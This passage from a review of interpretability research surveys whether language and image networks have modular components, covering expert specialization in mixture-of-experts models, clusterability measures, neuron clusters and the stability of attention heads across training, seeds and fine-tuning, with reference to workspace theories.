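*RouterInterp* (2026) describes what it calls superposed specialization, in which an expert specializes in several unrelated kinds of text rather than one subject. For example, an expert might handle patent claims, chess notation and recipes. Such an expert would resemble a polysemantic neuron, and counting its tokens by broad subject could make it look unspecialized. If experts did divide by subject, each subject's tokens would go mostly to a few dedicated experts.

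Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialize in narrow tasks. For each of hundreds of experts in three models, they collected the 20 texts on which the expert added the largest vectors to the residual stream, and had another language model describe the expert's function from them. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a system for formatting documents. Another continues patent and legal text, and a third completes abbreviations from role-playing games. Most descriptions could be used to predict accurately which other texts would strongly activate the expert.

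These descriptions have the same weakness as the early descriptions of MLP neurons, since an expert's strongest effects may not represent what it usually does. Herbst and colleagues therefore tested 30 experts in OLMoE, an open model, on new sentences written to match the experts' descriptions. In most cases, the expert was among the eight that most promoted the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the expert was idle 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected if the eight experts were chosen at random. The test is good evidence that the router selects an expert for text that matches its description, but weaker evidence that the expert does what the description says.

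Herbst and colleagues also found that single neurons inside experts were better at identifying concepts, such as parts of speech, than single neurons in ordinary MLP blocks. The advantage was greater in models that select a smaller share of their experts. However, they tested each expert only on tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly sorted the tokens.

### Specialized neurons in mixed experts

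Subject preferences and mixed experts are compatible if the specialization is mostly within experts. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured the importance of each neuron for a set of texts as

$$I = \lVert w\rVert \sqrt{\sum_t (p_t\,a_t)^2}$$

Here $p_t$ is the expert's routing weight at token $t$, $a_t$ is the neuron's activation, and $w$ is the vector the neuron adds to the residual stream. A very active neuron can therefore score low if the router rarely selects its expert.

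One study tested six models on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code, and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each kind of text. Two samples from the same domain shared 58–74% of these neurons, compared with 15–24% for samples from different domains. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. Routing alone couldn't explain the result, because the two same-domain samples also had similar top neurons inside each expert.

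For a given domain, 13–23% of the experts in a layer held more than their expected share of the neurons selected only for that domain. Together these experts held 66–83% of such neurons. The router sent them more tokens from that domain than from others, by 4 to 26 percentage points depending on the model, but they still processed text from other domains.

The measurements also rule out the simple account in which a few heavily used experts handle every domain. If experts differed only in how heavily they were used, a heavily used expert would hold neurons for every domain in the usual proportions. Domains still shared many neurons, and only 28–40% of a domain's selected neurons were exclusive to it. That figure probably understates specialization by subject, because Zhou and colleagues counted multiple-choice questions and free-form answers in the same subject as separate domains.

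Interventions on routing also support the view that experts partly specialize by subject. *What Gets Activated* (2026) raised or lowered the routing weights of experts associated with a domain. In a DeepSeek model, the mathematics score was 0.87 with the weights raised and 0.81 with them lowered. In a Qwen model, the scores differed by only about 0.01. These experts contribute to mathematics, but lowering their weights leaves most of the ability intact.

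### Experts trained for cognitive domains

Designers can also assign the functions themselves. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, made four copies of every layer in two small language models. Each copy included the attention heads as well as the MLP block, and the router sent each token to one of the four. The researchers intended the copies to become experts in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world, and trained them in three stages:

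1. They trained the experts on 3,055 worked examples. Another language model had assigned each sentence to one of the four domains, and only the matching expert's MLP block processed it.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without domain labels.

The division largely persisted through the third stage, although nothing in that stage required it. The router sent most tokens in math problems to the logic expert and most tokens in texts about empathy to the social expert. Removing the logic expert sharply lowered math scores, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. The division was less clear on some other tasks. For instance, removing the world expert also hurt performance on social problems.

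The model's early layers mostly used the language expert, and removing that expert usually reduced performance on every benchmark to about chance. Removing language units from ordinary models has a similar effect, even though this model has separate experts for reasoning.

Specialization improved performance only modestly. Averaged over the benchmarks, the Llama version scored 36.3, compared with 33.6 for a control model trained with sentences assigned to experts at random and 35.8 for a model without experts. The corresponding OLMo scores were 38.7, 37.6 and 37.7. The later *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2026) extends the work to models with 3 billion parameters and concludes that the design matches or outperforms comparable models.

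The trained experts can also be used to test the localizers, because the researchers know which expert should contain the units each localizer is looking for. In the 2025 models, the language localizer mostly picked units in the language expert, and the arithmetic localizer mostly picked units in the logic expert. The theory-of-mind localizer failed to find the social expert, and AlKhamissi and colleagues suspect that its ten pairs of stories are too few. Its failure in ordinary models is therefore weak evidence that they lack units specialized for theory of mind.

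### Emergent and imposed specialization

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* shows that a transformer can keep a division into broad abilities once designers have set it up, but not that transformers develop this division themselves. The study by Han and colleagues is evidence that they do, because nothing in the models' architecture or training assigned abilities to neurons. In ordinary mixture-of-experts models, designers set the boundaries between experts and training determines the experts' functions. The results of Zhou and colleagues suggest that the functions only partly follow those boundaries.

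The first indicator by Butlin and colleagues doesn't depend on how specialization arose, so the four trained experts could count as modules. They are easier to identify and remove than groups of neurons scattered through ordinary MLP blocks. But they are less parallel, because only one expert processes a given token in each layer. When AlKhamissi and colleagues let two experts process each token, the OLMo version improved slightly, but the Llama version's score on math word problems fell from 34.7 to 27.9.

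Most mixture-of-experts models run several experts on the same token and add their outputs, but the router still differs from the competition in workspace theory. Dehaene's processors all work at once and compete to get their results into the workspace, whereas an expert that the router doesn't select produces no result.

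## Measures of modularity and clusterability

Most of the studies described so far began with a function and looked for the components that perform it. Researchers can also begin with the connections between neurons and check whether the network divides into groups. A network is structurally modular if its neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. It is functionally modular if each group does a different job. A network can be structurally modular without being functionally modular, like a company whose offices rarely phone each other but each handle sales, accounts and repairs for their own city.

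### The normalized cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity from the weights alone. They treated each neuron as a node in a graph and used the absolute value of the weight between two neurons as the strength of the edge between them. For a division of the network into groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$, the normalized cut is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar X_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

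Here $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the edges leaving group $i$. The volume, $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$, is the sum of the edge weights at each neuron in the group, so an edge within the group counts twice and an edge leaving it counts once. A low n-cut means the network is clusterable.

An example network has inputs $a_1$ and $a_2$, hidden neurons $b_1$ and $b_2$, and outputs $c_1$ and $c_2$. The edges $a_1b_1$, $b_1c_1$, $a_2b_2$ and $b_2c_2$ have weight 3, and the four diagonal edges ($a_1b_2$, $a_2b_1$, $b_1c_2$ and $b_2c_1$) have weight 1.

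| Groups | Weight leaving each group | Volumes | n-cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\{a_1,b_1,c_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_2,c_2\}$ | 4 | 16 and 16 | 0.50 |
| $\{a_1,b_2,c_1\}$ and $\{a_2,b_1,c_2\}$ | 12 | 16 and 16 | 1.50 |
| $\{a_1\}$ and the other five | 4 | 4 and 28 | 1.14 |

The last row shows why the formula divides by volume. Splitting off a single neuron cuts no more weight than the good division, but all of that neuron's edges then lead out of its group. The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the average share of a group's connection weight that leads out of it, which is 25% for the good division and 75% for the bad one.

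Large networks have too many possible divisions to check, so Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, an approximate algorithm for finding a good division. They set it to find 12 groups.

### Clusters in image networks

An n-cut means little without a baseline, so Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with untrained networks and with copies whose weights were randomly rearranged within each layer. The rearranged copies matter because a few very large weights can make any network look clusterable.

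None of the tested networks was a transformer. Most were image classifiers, either MLPs or convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. Some MLPs learned to compute polynomials instead. The table shows some of the results. In the pruned networks, training also removed 90% of the weights.

| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut of shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, handwritten digits | 10.02 | 10.17 |
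| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Same, pruned and trained with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| Small convolutional network, digits, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 |
| VGG-16, photographs | 7.80 | 8.21 |
| ResNet-50, photographs | 4.13 | 4.19 |

Untrained MLPs scored between 10.2 and 10.4, so training made them more clusterable. All the MLPs in the table were also more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies, and six large photograph classifiers were each more clusterable than at least 99 of their 100 copies. But the differences are small. In the pruned MLP, 74% of a group's connection weight leads out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies. The small convolutional network was less clusterable than its shuffled copies.

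Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when different parts of a network compute different things. To test this, they trained networks on images of two digits side by side. Some networks were trained to add two unrelated digits and output the last digit of the sum, which they could do by processing each half of the image separately. Others were trained to identify a digit from two images of it. After pruning, the addition networks had an average n-cut of 8.46, well below the 9.18 of their shuffled copies, while the identification networks averaged 8.92, compared with 9.04 for their shuffled copies. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show which neurons processed which half. A second test went against the hypothesis, because networks trained on both digits and patterns of lines were no more clusterable than networks trained only on the lines.

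### How much separation specialization takes

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network with a modular structure and then measured functional specialization. The network had two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each, and each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half therefore needed only one bit of information from the other.

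They varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that existed, and measured structural modularity with a standard score called $Q$. It is the share of connections that lie inside groups, minus the share expected if the connections were random. For this network,

$$Q = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

so $Q$ runs from 0 for a fully connected network to 0.5 for two separate halves. On two of three measures of specialization, the halves began to specialize in their own digits only when $Q$ passed 0.49. At that point, fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction remained. The third measure rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4.

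Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with smaller halves and different measures, including ablation. They also found that specialization was stronger when the two digits were statistically independent, when neurons or connections were scarce, and when each half had its own input. Specialization also changed while the network processed a single pair of digits. In densely connected networks, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate.

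At $p = 0.01$, about 1% of the connections at each half of the recurrent networks lead to the other half, whereas 34% to 87% of the connection weight led out of the groups in the image networks in the table above. This comparison is rough because the recurrent networks were small and had two groups instead of 12, so the threshold may not carry over. Still, the slight clusterability that Filan and colleagues found is very weak evidence that the clusters have separate functions. Low clusterability is not good evidence against separate functions either, because a function can have its own neurons even if they are scattered through a densely connected network.

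### Why the residual stream complicates the graph

Computing an n-cut for a transformer requires first deciding what counts as an edge. In an ordinary MLP, a single weight connects each pair of neurons in neighboring layers, but in a transformer no weight directly connects a head to a later head or neuron, because every component reaches later ones through the residual stream.

One option is to treat the coordinates of the stream as nodes, but the n-cut then depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the stream has two dimensions. Neuron A writes along (1, 0), and a later neuron B reads along the same direction. Neuron C writes along (0, 1), and a later neuron D reads along that. The graph falls into two unconnected groups, so its n-cut is 0. Rotating everything by 45 degrees, so that A and B use (0.71, 0.71) and C and D use (−0.71, 0.71), leaves the network's computation unchanged, because B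 still receives all of A's output and none of C's. But every neuron now has equally strong connections to both coordinates, and the same division has an n-cut of 1. Apart from details of normalization, an analyst can rotate the stream of a real transformer in the same way.

The other option is to leave out the coordinates and connect each writer to each later reader by the dot product of their directions. Rotation doesn't change these products. However, GPT-2 small would have about 620 million edges between neurons in different MLP blocks, roughly five times as many as the model has parameters. Most of them would be accidental, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never exactly perpendicular. The graph would also include routes that ordinary text never activates. And it wouldn't show that a head's connections between positions depend on where it attends, which changes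 with the input.

In workspace theories, specialists exchange information through a common store, so a transformer can have modules in this sense even if its parts use the residual stream heavily. But that heavy use makes graph measures designed for simpler networks a poor test of whether a transformer has such specialists. Researchers have therefore mostly grouped the parts of transformers by their behavior.

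### Neuron clusters in T5

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, divided the neurons in each MLP block of Google's T5 language model into 16 equal clusters. They used a method called MoEfication, which groups neurons that tend to be active together. The method is named after mixture-of-experts models, and they also found concentrations of specialized neurons in the experts of one such model. Neurons in the same block aren't connected to each other, so the T5 clusters aren't structural modules in Filan and colleagues' sense, but they could still be functional modules.

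Zhang and colleagues tested the neurons on 576 small problems of three kinds. In 529 of them, the neuron's activation had to distinguish two senses of a word. Another 39 concerned true and false statements about a given relation, and eight were language tasks such as judging sentiment. For each problem, they labeled the best-performing 1% of neurons in a layer as specialists. They considered a cluster functional if it contained significantly more specialists for one kind of problem than expected by chance ($p < 0.001$).

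| Model and clusters | Functional for word senses (%) | Functional for facts (%) | Functional for tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random clusters | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Trained, random clusters | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| Trained, MoEfication clusters | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

The middle row is the most informative baseline. Even random clusters often pass the test for word senses, because neurons that do well on one pair of senses tend to do well on others, so a cluster that happens to contain a few of them passes for many pairs. Real clustering adds little to the share that pass for word senses, but multiplies it by about 17 for tasks. Even so, specialists were only about 3.3 times as common in the functional clusters for tasks as they would be if spread evenly. With 16 clusters, that puts only about a fifth of the specialists in one cluster.

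The specialist neurons for different problems also overlapped. In untrained models, two sets shared about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance. In trained models, sets for problems of the same kind overlapped much more than sets for different kinds, but some neurons did well on both facts and tasks.

For the next test, Zhang and colleagues divided each block into 96 clusters and added noise to those that best predicted the answers to four tasks. Disturbing 10% of the clusters in the last four layers, or about 3% of all clusters, lowered accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. When they disturbed more than 6% of the neurons, disturbing whole clusters did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster work together. But accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used to choose the clusters.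 The results show that the clusters matter for language tasks, but they are not evidence that each one serves a particular task.

Zhang and colleagues also compared successive snapshots of T5 during training, ranking the clusters and the neurons by how well they predicted each answer. The cluster ranking barely changed between snapshots after about 15% of training, while the neuron ranking didn't settle until about 75%. They conclude that a model first learns a coarse division of labor and then refines the individual neurons. Averages over many neurons fluctuate less than single neurons do, but this can't fully explain the difference, because random clusters settled more slowly than the real ones. The result may still be biased because the clusters came from the finished model.

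### Neurons for particular subjects

In *Modularity in Transformers*, Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024) looked for neurons that matter for one subject in Mistral 7B and for one class of images in a vision transformer. They compared each neuron's average activation on a given kind of text with its average on a broad sample, and removed the most selective neurons until the model's accuracy on that kind of text had fallen by 20%. This required removing about 3.4% of Mistral's MLP neurons on average.

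Some of the selective damage made sense. After the researchers removed neurons for PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, Mistral kept 65% of its original score on professional medicine questions and 98% on professional law. It makes less sense that removing the neurons for philosophy papers reduced accuracy on proceedings of the European Parliament to 44% of its original level, but accuracy on the philosophy papers only to 78%. In the vision model, the removals became much less selective when the researchers aimed for an 80% drop.

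Pochinkov and colleagues also selected neurons in randomly initialized copies of both models. The overlap between subjects followed a surprisingly similar pattern to that in the trained models. Training reduced many of the largest overlaps between unrelated subjects, and kept or increased the overlap between related ones, such as two collections of medical text. They interpret the similarity as evidence that some useful structure exists before training. A simpler explanation is that texts on related subjects share words, so they activate similar neurons in any network. Overlap between selected neurons is therefore poor evidence of a shared function unless it clearly exceeds the overlap in an untrained model.

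When MoEfication was applied to Mistral, the selected neurons were more concentrated in certain clusters than those of the random model. The effect was weaker in the middle layers than in the early and late ones.

### Communities of weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, worked on a much coarser scale, with "modules" that are whole weight matrices, such as the query matrix for all the heads in one layer. They studied two Llama 2 models and the related model Vicuna, and used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions to connect skills to matrices.

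ChatGPT labeled the skills that each question required. A pruning program then removed the weights that seemed least important for each set of questions. A matrix received a high score for a set if most of its weights survived and the model's accuracy changed little. The strength of the link between skill $i$ and matrix $k$ is

$$B_{ik} = \sum_j (\text{questions in set } j \text{ that need skill } i)\times(\text{score of matrix } k \text{ on set } j)$$

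If a skill appears in 60 questions of one set and 10 of another, and a matrix scores 0.8 and 0.5 on them, the link between the skill and the matrix has strength 60 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.5 = 53. Bhandari and colleagues connected matrices that had similar links to skills, then used a standard algorithm to find communities among them.

Each community had its own mixture of skills, but the skills didn't group together by the categories of cognitive science, such as memory, language and social cognition. The researchers then trained only the matrices in the community associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than training a random selection of the same size, but it gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and training all the matrices worked best.

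Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are widely distributed. The study can't rule out finer specialization, because a matrix that serves dozens of heads would look unspecialized even if each head had only one function. The training result is also indirect evidence, because the best place to change a model isn't necessarily where it already performs the function, as with edits to facts.

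### Training networks to separate their functions

Researchers can change training to encourage clearer modules. Filan and colleagues added a penalty for high n-cuts, which reduced the n-cut of small pruned digit networks from 7.11 to 5.51 but also lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%. Another method needed less computation. Before training, it gave each neuron one of ten random tags and strengthened the connections between neurons with the same tag. After training and pruning, larger digit networks had an n-cut of 5.75, compared with 8.88 without this change, and were just as accurate. The tags were unrelated to the digits, so a low n-cut can result from a network's initial weights and doesn't necessarily reflect a division of labor.

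Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, point out that earlier training for clusterability did not reliably make the clusters more specialized. They instead made groups of neurons compete. For each image, only the group with the strongest activation stays on. The training loss includes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{route}} = \text{average of } H(q(x)) - H(\bar q)$$

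where $q(x)$ is the distribution of preference over groups for image $x$, $\bar q$ is its average over many images, and $H$ is entropy, which is highest when the preference is evenly spread. With two groups, suppose one image prefers the first by 0.9 to 0.1 and another prefers the second by the same margin. The loss is then 0.33 − 0.69 = −0.37 after rounding. If both images prefer the same group, or neither has a preference, the loss is 0. The network therefore does best by choosing clearly and using all its groups.

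On photographs from 100 classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs, used the same group about three times as often as chance would predict, although the routing loss did not use class labels. When all the groups stayed on during training, they still specialized, but they depended on each other and worked poorly alone. Groups can therefore specialize without being separable, even when the designers define the groups.

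This method applies to image networks. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead removed most of the connections in transformers (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). They trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with everything else ablated. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with a similar loss.

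The circuit for one task, closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP block detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits while leaving the rest of the network intact generally caused a severe drop in performance on the tasks.

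Sparsity also removes much of the ambiguity about the axes of the residual stream. Rotating the stream would make most of the zero weights nonzero, so a sparse model has a preferred set of axes, which makes its graph more meaningful than an ordinary transformer's. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

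These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. In harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over nodes that also had other functions, so small circuits aren't always separate from each other.

One of the circuits revealed a weakness that ordinary models share. This circuit tracks how deeply a Python list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so a long enough list should make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the sparse model, and long lists caused the same error in ordinary transformers of similar ability. Those models may therefore use a similar mechanism, even though their weights don't separate it as clearly.

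## Whether components keep their jobs during training and across models

Most of the studies described so far examined finished models, and usually only one copy of each. They leave open whether a head had the same job earlier in training, and whether a second copy of the model would have an equivalent head. A component's job can be stable in four senses:

- Across inputs, if the component does the same job on different kinds of text.
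- Across training, if it keeps that job as training continues.
- Across random seeds, if a model with the same design and data but different random starting weights has an equivalent component.
- Across sizes and families, if larger models and models from other developers have one too.

Consistency within one model does not imply consistency across models. A head might do the same job on every text from early in training onward, even though no other model has a head like it.

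Heads in different models can't be matched by their numbers, so "equivalent" also needs a careful definition. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, interact with the same kinds of components, or occupy similar regions of weight space. Trott treats a shared function as the minimum and the rest as further evidence.

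### The name circuit over 300 billion tokens

The Pythia models are well suited to studying stability across training because each has 154 public checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four tasks: completing the sentence about Mary and John, choosing "he" or "she" for a name, giving an end year later than the start year, and making a verb agree with its subject. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

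Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion, a tenth of the way through training. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, a type that promotes the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this behavior near the end of training, just as head 11.0 gained it. The model's performance stayed roughly the same. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may contribute to this, but they did not test how one head comes to replace another.

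The study gives examples of component turnover and plots the overlap between circuits, but it doesn't report an overall turnover rate. The circuits gradually became more like their final versions, and their components tended to change less in larger models. The circuit for pronouns still changed substantially late in training.

For the name task, they also tested whether the model kept the same algorithm. At each checkpoint, they identified the name movers, S-inhibition heads and other types again, then measured how much of the effect at each stage of the circuit came from heads of the expected types. For example, if ablating every head that feeds the name movers changes the logit difference by 2.0, and the S-inhibition heads account for 1.2 of this, the score for that stage is 60%. Once the circuit had formed, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage. They did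 not shift dramatically when individual heads changed jobs.

A role can therefore persist while the heads that perform it change. Pythia-160M continued to have name movers, but they were not always the same heads. The test for each type of head was fairly lenient, however, because a head needed to score only 10% to pass. A head that at first did almost nothing but move names could still count as a name mover if it later did so only occasionally.

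The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, and name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens in all of them. Larger models used more components, apparently because more heads shared each role, not because each head became more specialized. The circuits in the larger models had duplicate-token heads, but the one in Pythia-160M did not. Copy-suppression heads do the same operation in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models but have opposite effects on the task. In GPT-2 small, they lower the right name's score. In Pythia, both names are already likely when these heads act, and the heads help by suppressing the name that occurs more often, which is the wrong one.

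### Heads that resolve ambiguous words

In "She liked the marinated lamb", the word "marinated" shows that "lamb" means meat. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that carry this kind of clue to the ambiguous word. They measured how far apart a model's representations of the ambiguous word were in pairs of sentences. In Pythia-14M, these distances explained 15% of the variation in people's ratings of how related the meanings were, and in Pythia-410M they explained 52%.

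The smaller model improved fastest between about 2 and 4 billion tokens of training. Two heads in the third layer, 3.1 and 3.2 (counting from one here), began to attend strongly to the clue at around the same time. Rivière and Trott then ablated heads at each checkpoint by setting a head's query and key matrices to zero, so that it could no longer use the tokens to choose where to attend. Ablating heads 3.1 and 3.2 removed about 21 percentage points more of the model's original performance than ablating other heads in the same layer. Head 3.1 mattered more early in training and head 3.2 later, a shift they call "passing the baton".

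They also varied the inputs. In "the friendly sort of lamb", head 3.1 still attended to "friendly", but head 3.2 attended mainly to "of". When the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat", mostly different heads attended to it. The head that became more important, 3.2, was therefore the one tied more closely to word order. The ablations don't show that head 3.1 lost its more general ability, because they used only the original sentences, where the clue comes right before the ambiguous word.

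Several heads in Pythia-410M kept attending to the clue despite both changes, so they were more stable across inputs than the smaller model's heads. But ablating six of these stable heads had about one-thirtieth of the effect seen in the smaller model, and in the last layers it did no more damage than ablating control heads. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads overlap more in the larger model, which has 384 of them instead of 24.

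### The same model from different random starts

Trott tested whether previous-token heads are stable across seeds, using nine versions of each of four Pythia models. The heads typically emerged between steps 512 and 2,000, or after about 1 to 4 billion tokens. The strongest previous-token head in Pythia-14M was in the third layer in some versions and in the fourth in others.

Rivière and Trott found the same split for the heads that attend to clues about ambiguous words. This may not be independent evidence, since head 3.2 largely behaves like a previous-token head. They compare the result to small biological neural networks, in which different mechanisms can produce nearly identical activity. The comparison is about differences between networks, not changes in one brain over time.

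Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared heads without choosing a function first. They trained 26 kinds of small GPT-style model, with up to 50 copies of each. For every head $h$, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each other copy, and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n}\max_{h'}\,\cos\left(A_h, A_{h'}^{(n)}\right)$$

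Here $N$ is the number of copies, $A_h$ is the head's table of attention weights, and the cosine is averaged over 100 prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were also the least stable in other deep models.

Unrelated heads don't score zero, so a score of 0.70 indicates less similarity than it seems to. The first token can attend only to itself. On a two-token prompt, a head whose second token attends to the first has the weights (1, 0; 1, 0), and one whose second token attends to itself has (1, 0; 0, 1). These heads do opposite things, yet their similarity is 0.5. This may partly explain why scores fell on longer prompts, where the first token counts for less. Heads in the early and late layers also resembled others in their own layer, which makes a good match easier to find. The dip in the middle layers therefore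 partly reflects how distinctive the heads there are.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step, made heads in the deeper models more stable without noticeably changing performance. Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream was more stable across copies than the heads that write to it. They measured the two differently, so the size of the gap means little, but the result fits the idea that different sets of heads can supply similar information.

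### How identical heads come to differ

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* uses a toy model with a single attention layer to reproduce both the redundancy of heads and the abrupt appearance of new specializations. Each input is a list of noise tokens, one of which also contains a signal. The layer must output that token, and its output is the average of its heads' outputs.

In the simplest version, the signal always contains one hidden direction. It also contains a second, with a positive sign in half of the inputs and a negative sign in the other half. With two heads, learning has two phases:

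1. Both heads learn the constant direction. It helps on every input, so training pushes both heads the same way.
2. After a period in which the heads stay almost identical, small differences left over from their random starting weights grow. One head comes to look for the positive version of the signal and the other for the negative version.

In a simulation with 10,000-dimensional vectors, the second phase began about ten times later than the first. When several directions varied, the heads learned them one after another, starting with the one that varied most.

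The training data determine which roles exist in this model, and the random initialization influences which head fills each role. That would explain why two copies of a model can have the same kinds of heads in different places. Some heads also changed roles during training. When too many had moved toward one version of the signal, some later switched until the heads were evenly divided among the versions.

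Redundant heads also add noise in this model, because an ordinary softmax makes a head attend somewhere even when it doesn't match the current signal. Versions that let such heads switch off did better on some kinds of signal. The model has only one layer and no MLP blocks, so it can't be used to explain how a job moves between layers, as the successor role seems to have done in Pythia-160M.

### Neurons that recur

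*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reports a search for neurons that respond to the same text in five copies of a model. For each neuron, the researchers found the most strongly correlated neuron in each other copy and averaged these correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, computed the same way after randomly mixing the activations within each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. For example, a neuron whose best matches average 0.80 against a baseline of 0.25 has a difference of 0.55 and counts as universal.

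Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium, or about 1.3%, consistently activated on the same inputs as neurons in copies of the model trained from different random seeds. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation. One was active when the previous token contained a comma, another in medical text, and a third made years less likely as the next token. They were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons that each respond to a single feature.

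The low share of universal neurons doesn't show that the other neurons have functions unique to one copy. If each copy spreads the same function over a different combination of neurons, no single neuron will have a good match. The share also depends on the cutoff for a match. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found that 5.7% of neurons in GPT-2 small were universal with a cutoff of 0.5, but 11.3% with 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

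Nandan and colleagues also followed these neurons through training. A quarter of the way through, 4.7% of neurons were already universal, and over 80% of those were still universal at later checkpoints, rising to over 90% in the last two layers. Individual neurons in T5 settled only late in training, so universal neurons may settle earlier than most. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had little effect on the model's predictions. Those are about 95% of MLP neurons, so this result needs replication.

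### What fine-tuning changes

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it, either on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) studied how a model tracks the properties of things mentioned earlier in a text. Fine-tuning on arithmetic greatly improved this ability, but the model still used the same circuit. Each group of heads kept its role but had better information about where to find the right item. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites several other studies in which further training mostly reused or bypassed existing mechanisms. The retrieval heads that Wu and colleagues studied also fit this pattern.

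Other results show more change. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning broadly reorganized heads and made a new set critical. When performance on the new task was highest, reinforcement learning preserved 15.8 percentage points more of the original circuit than supervised fine-tuning did. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that further training produced new reasoning heads in a small Qwen model, with far fewer after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning.

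These findings could be compatible if fine-tuning strengthens the existing heads for abilities a model already has and recruits others for new tasks. None of these studies tests that explanation directly, but they suggest that a list of heads found in a base model needs rechecking after supervised fine-tuning, even if the roles are likely to survive.

### Stability and modules

A released model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so the finished model can have modules even if different heads did the same jobs earlier in training. Similarly, a brain region's function in adulthood doesn't depend on what it did in infancy. Turnover matters more for deciding what counts as the module. Head 4.6 stopped moving names a tenth of the way through training and other heads took over, so the module lasted only if it is defined as whichever heads move names at a given time.

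Stability across inputs matters for a finished model, but for many components it is the least tested of the four. Tigges and colleagues point out that researchers have not yet characterized what name movers do across ordinary text. The evidence that Pythia keeps its name movers comes from one kind of sentence.

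## The workspace reported in Claude and the question of separate processors

In 2023, Butlin and colleagues proposed their indicators and asked whether transformers meet them. On the most favorable reading they considered, attention heads and MLP blocks are the modules and the residual stream is the workspace.

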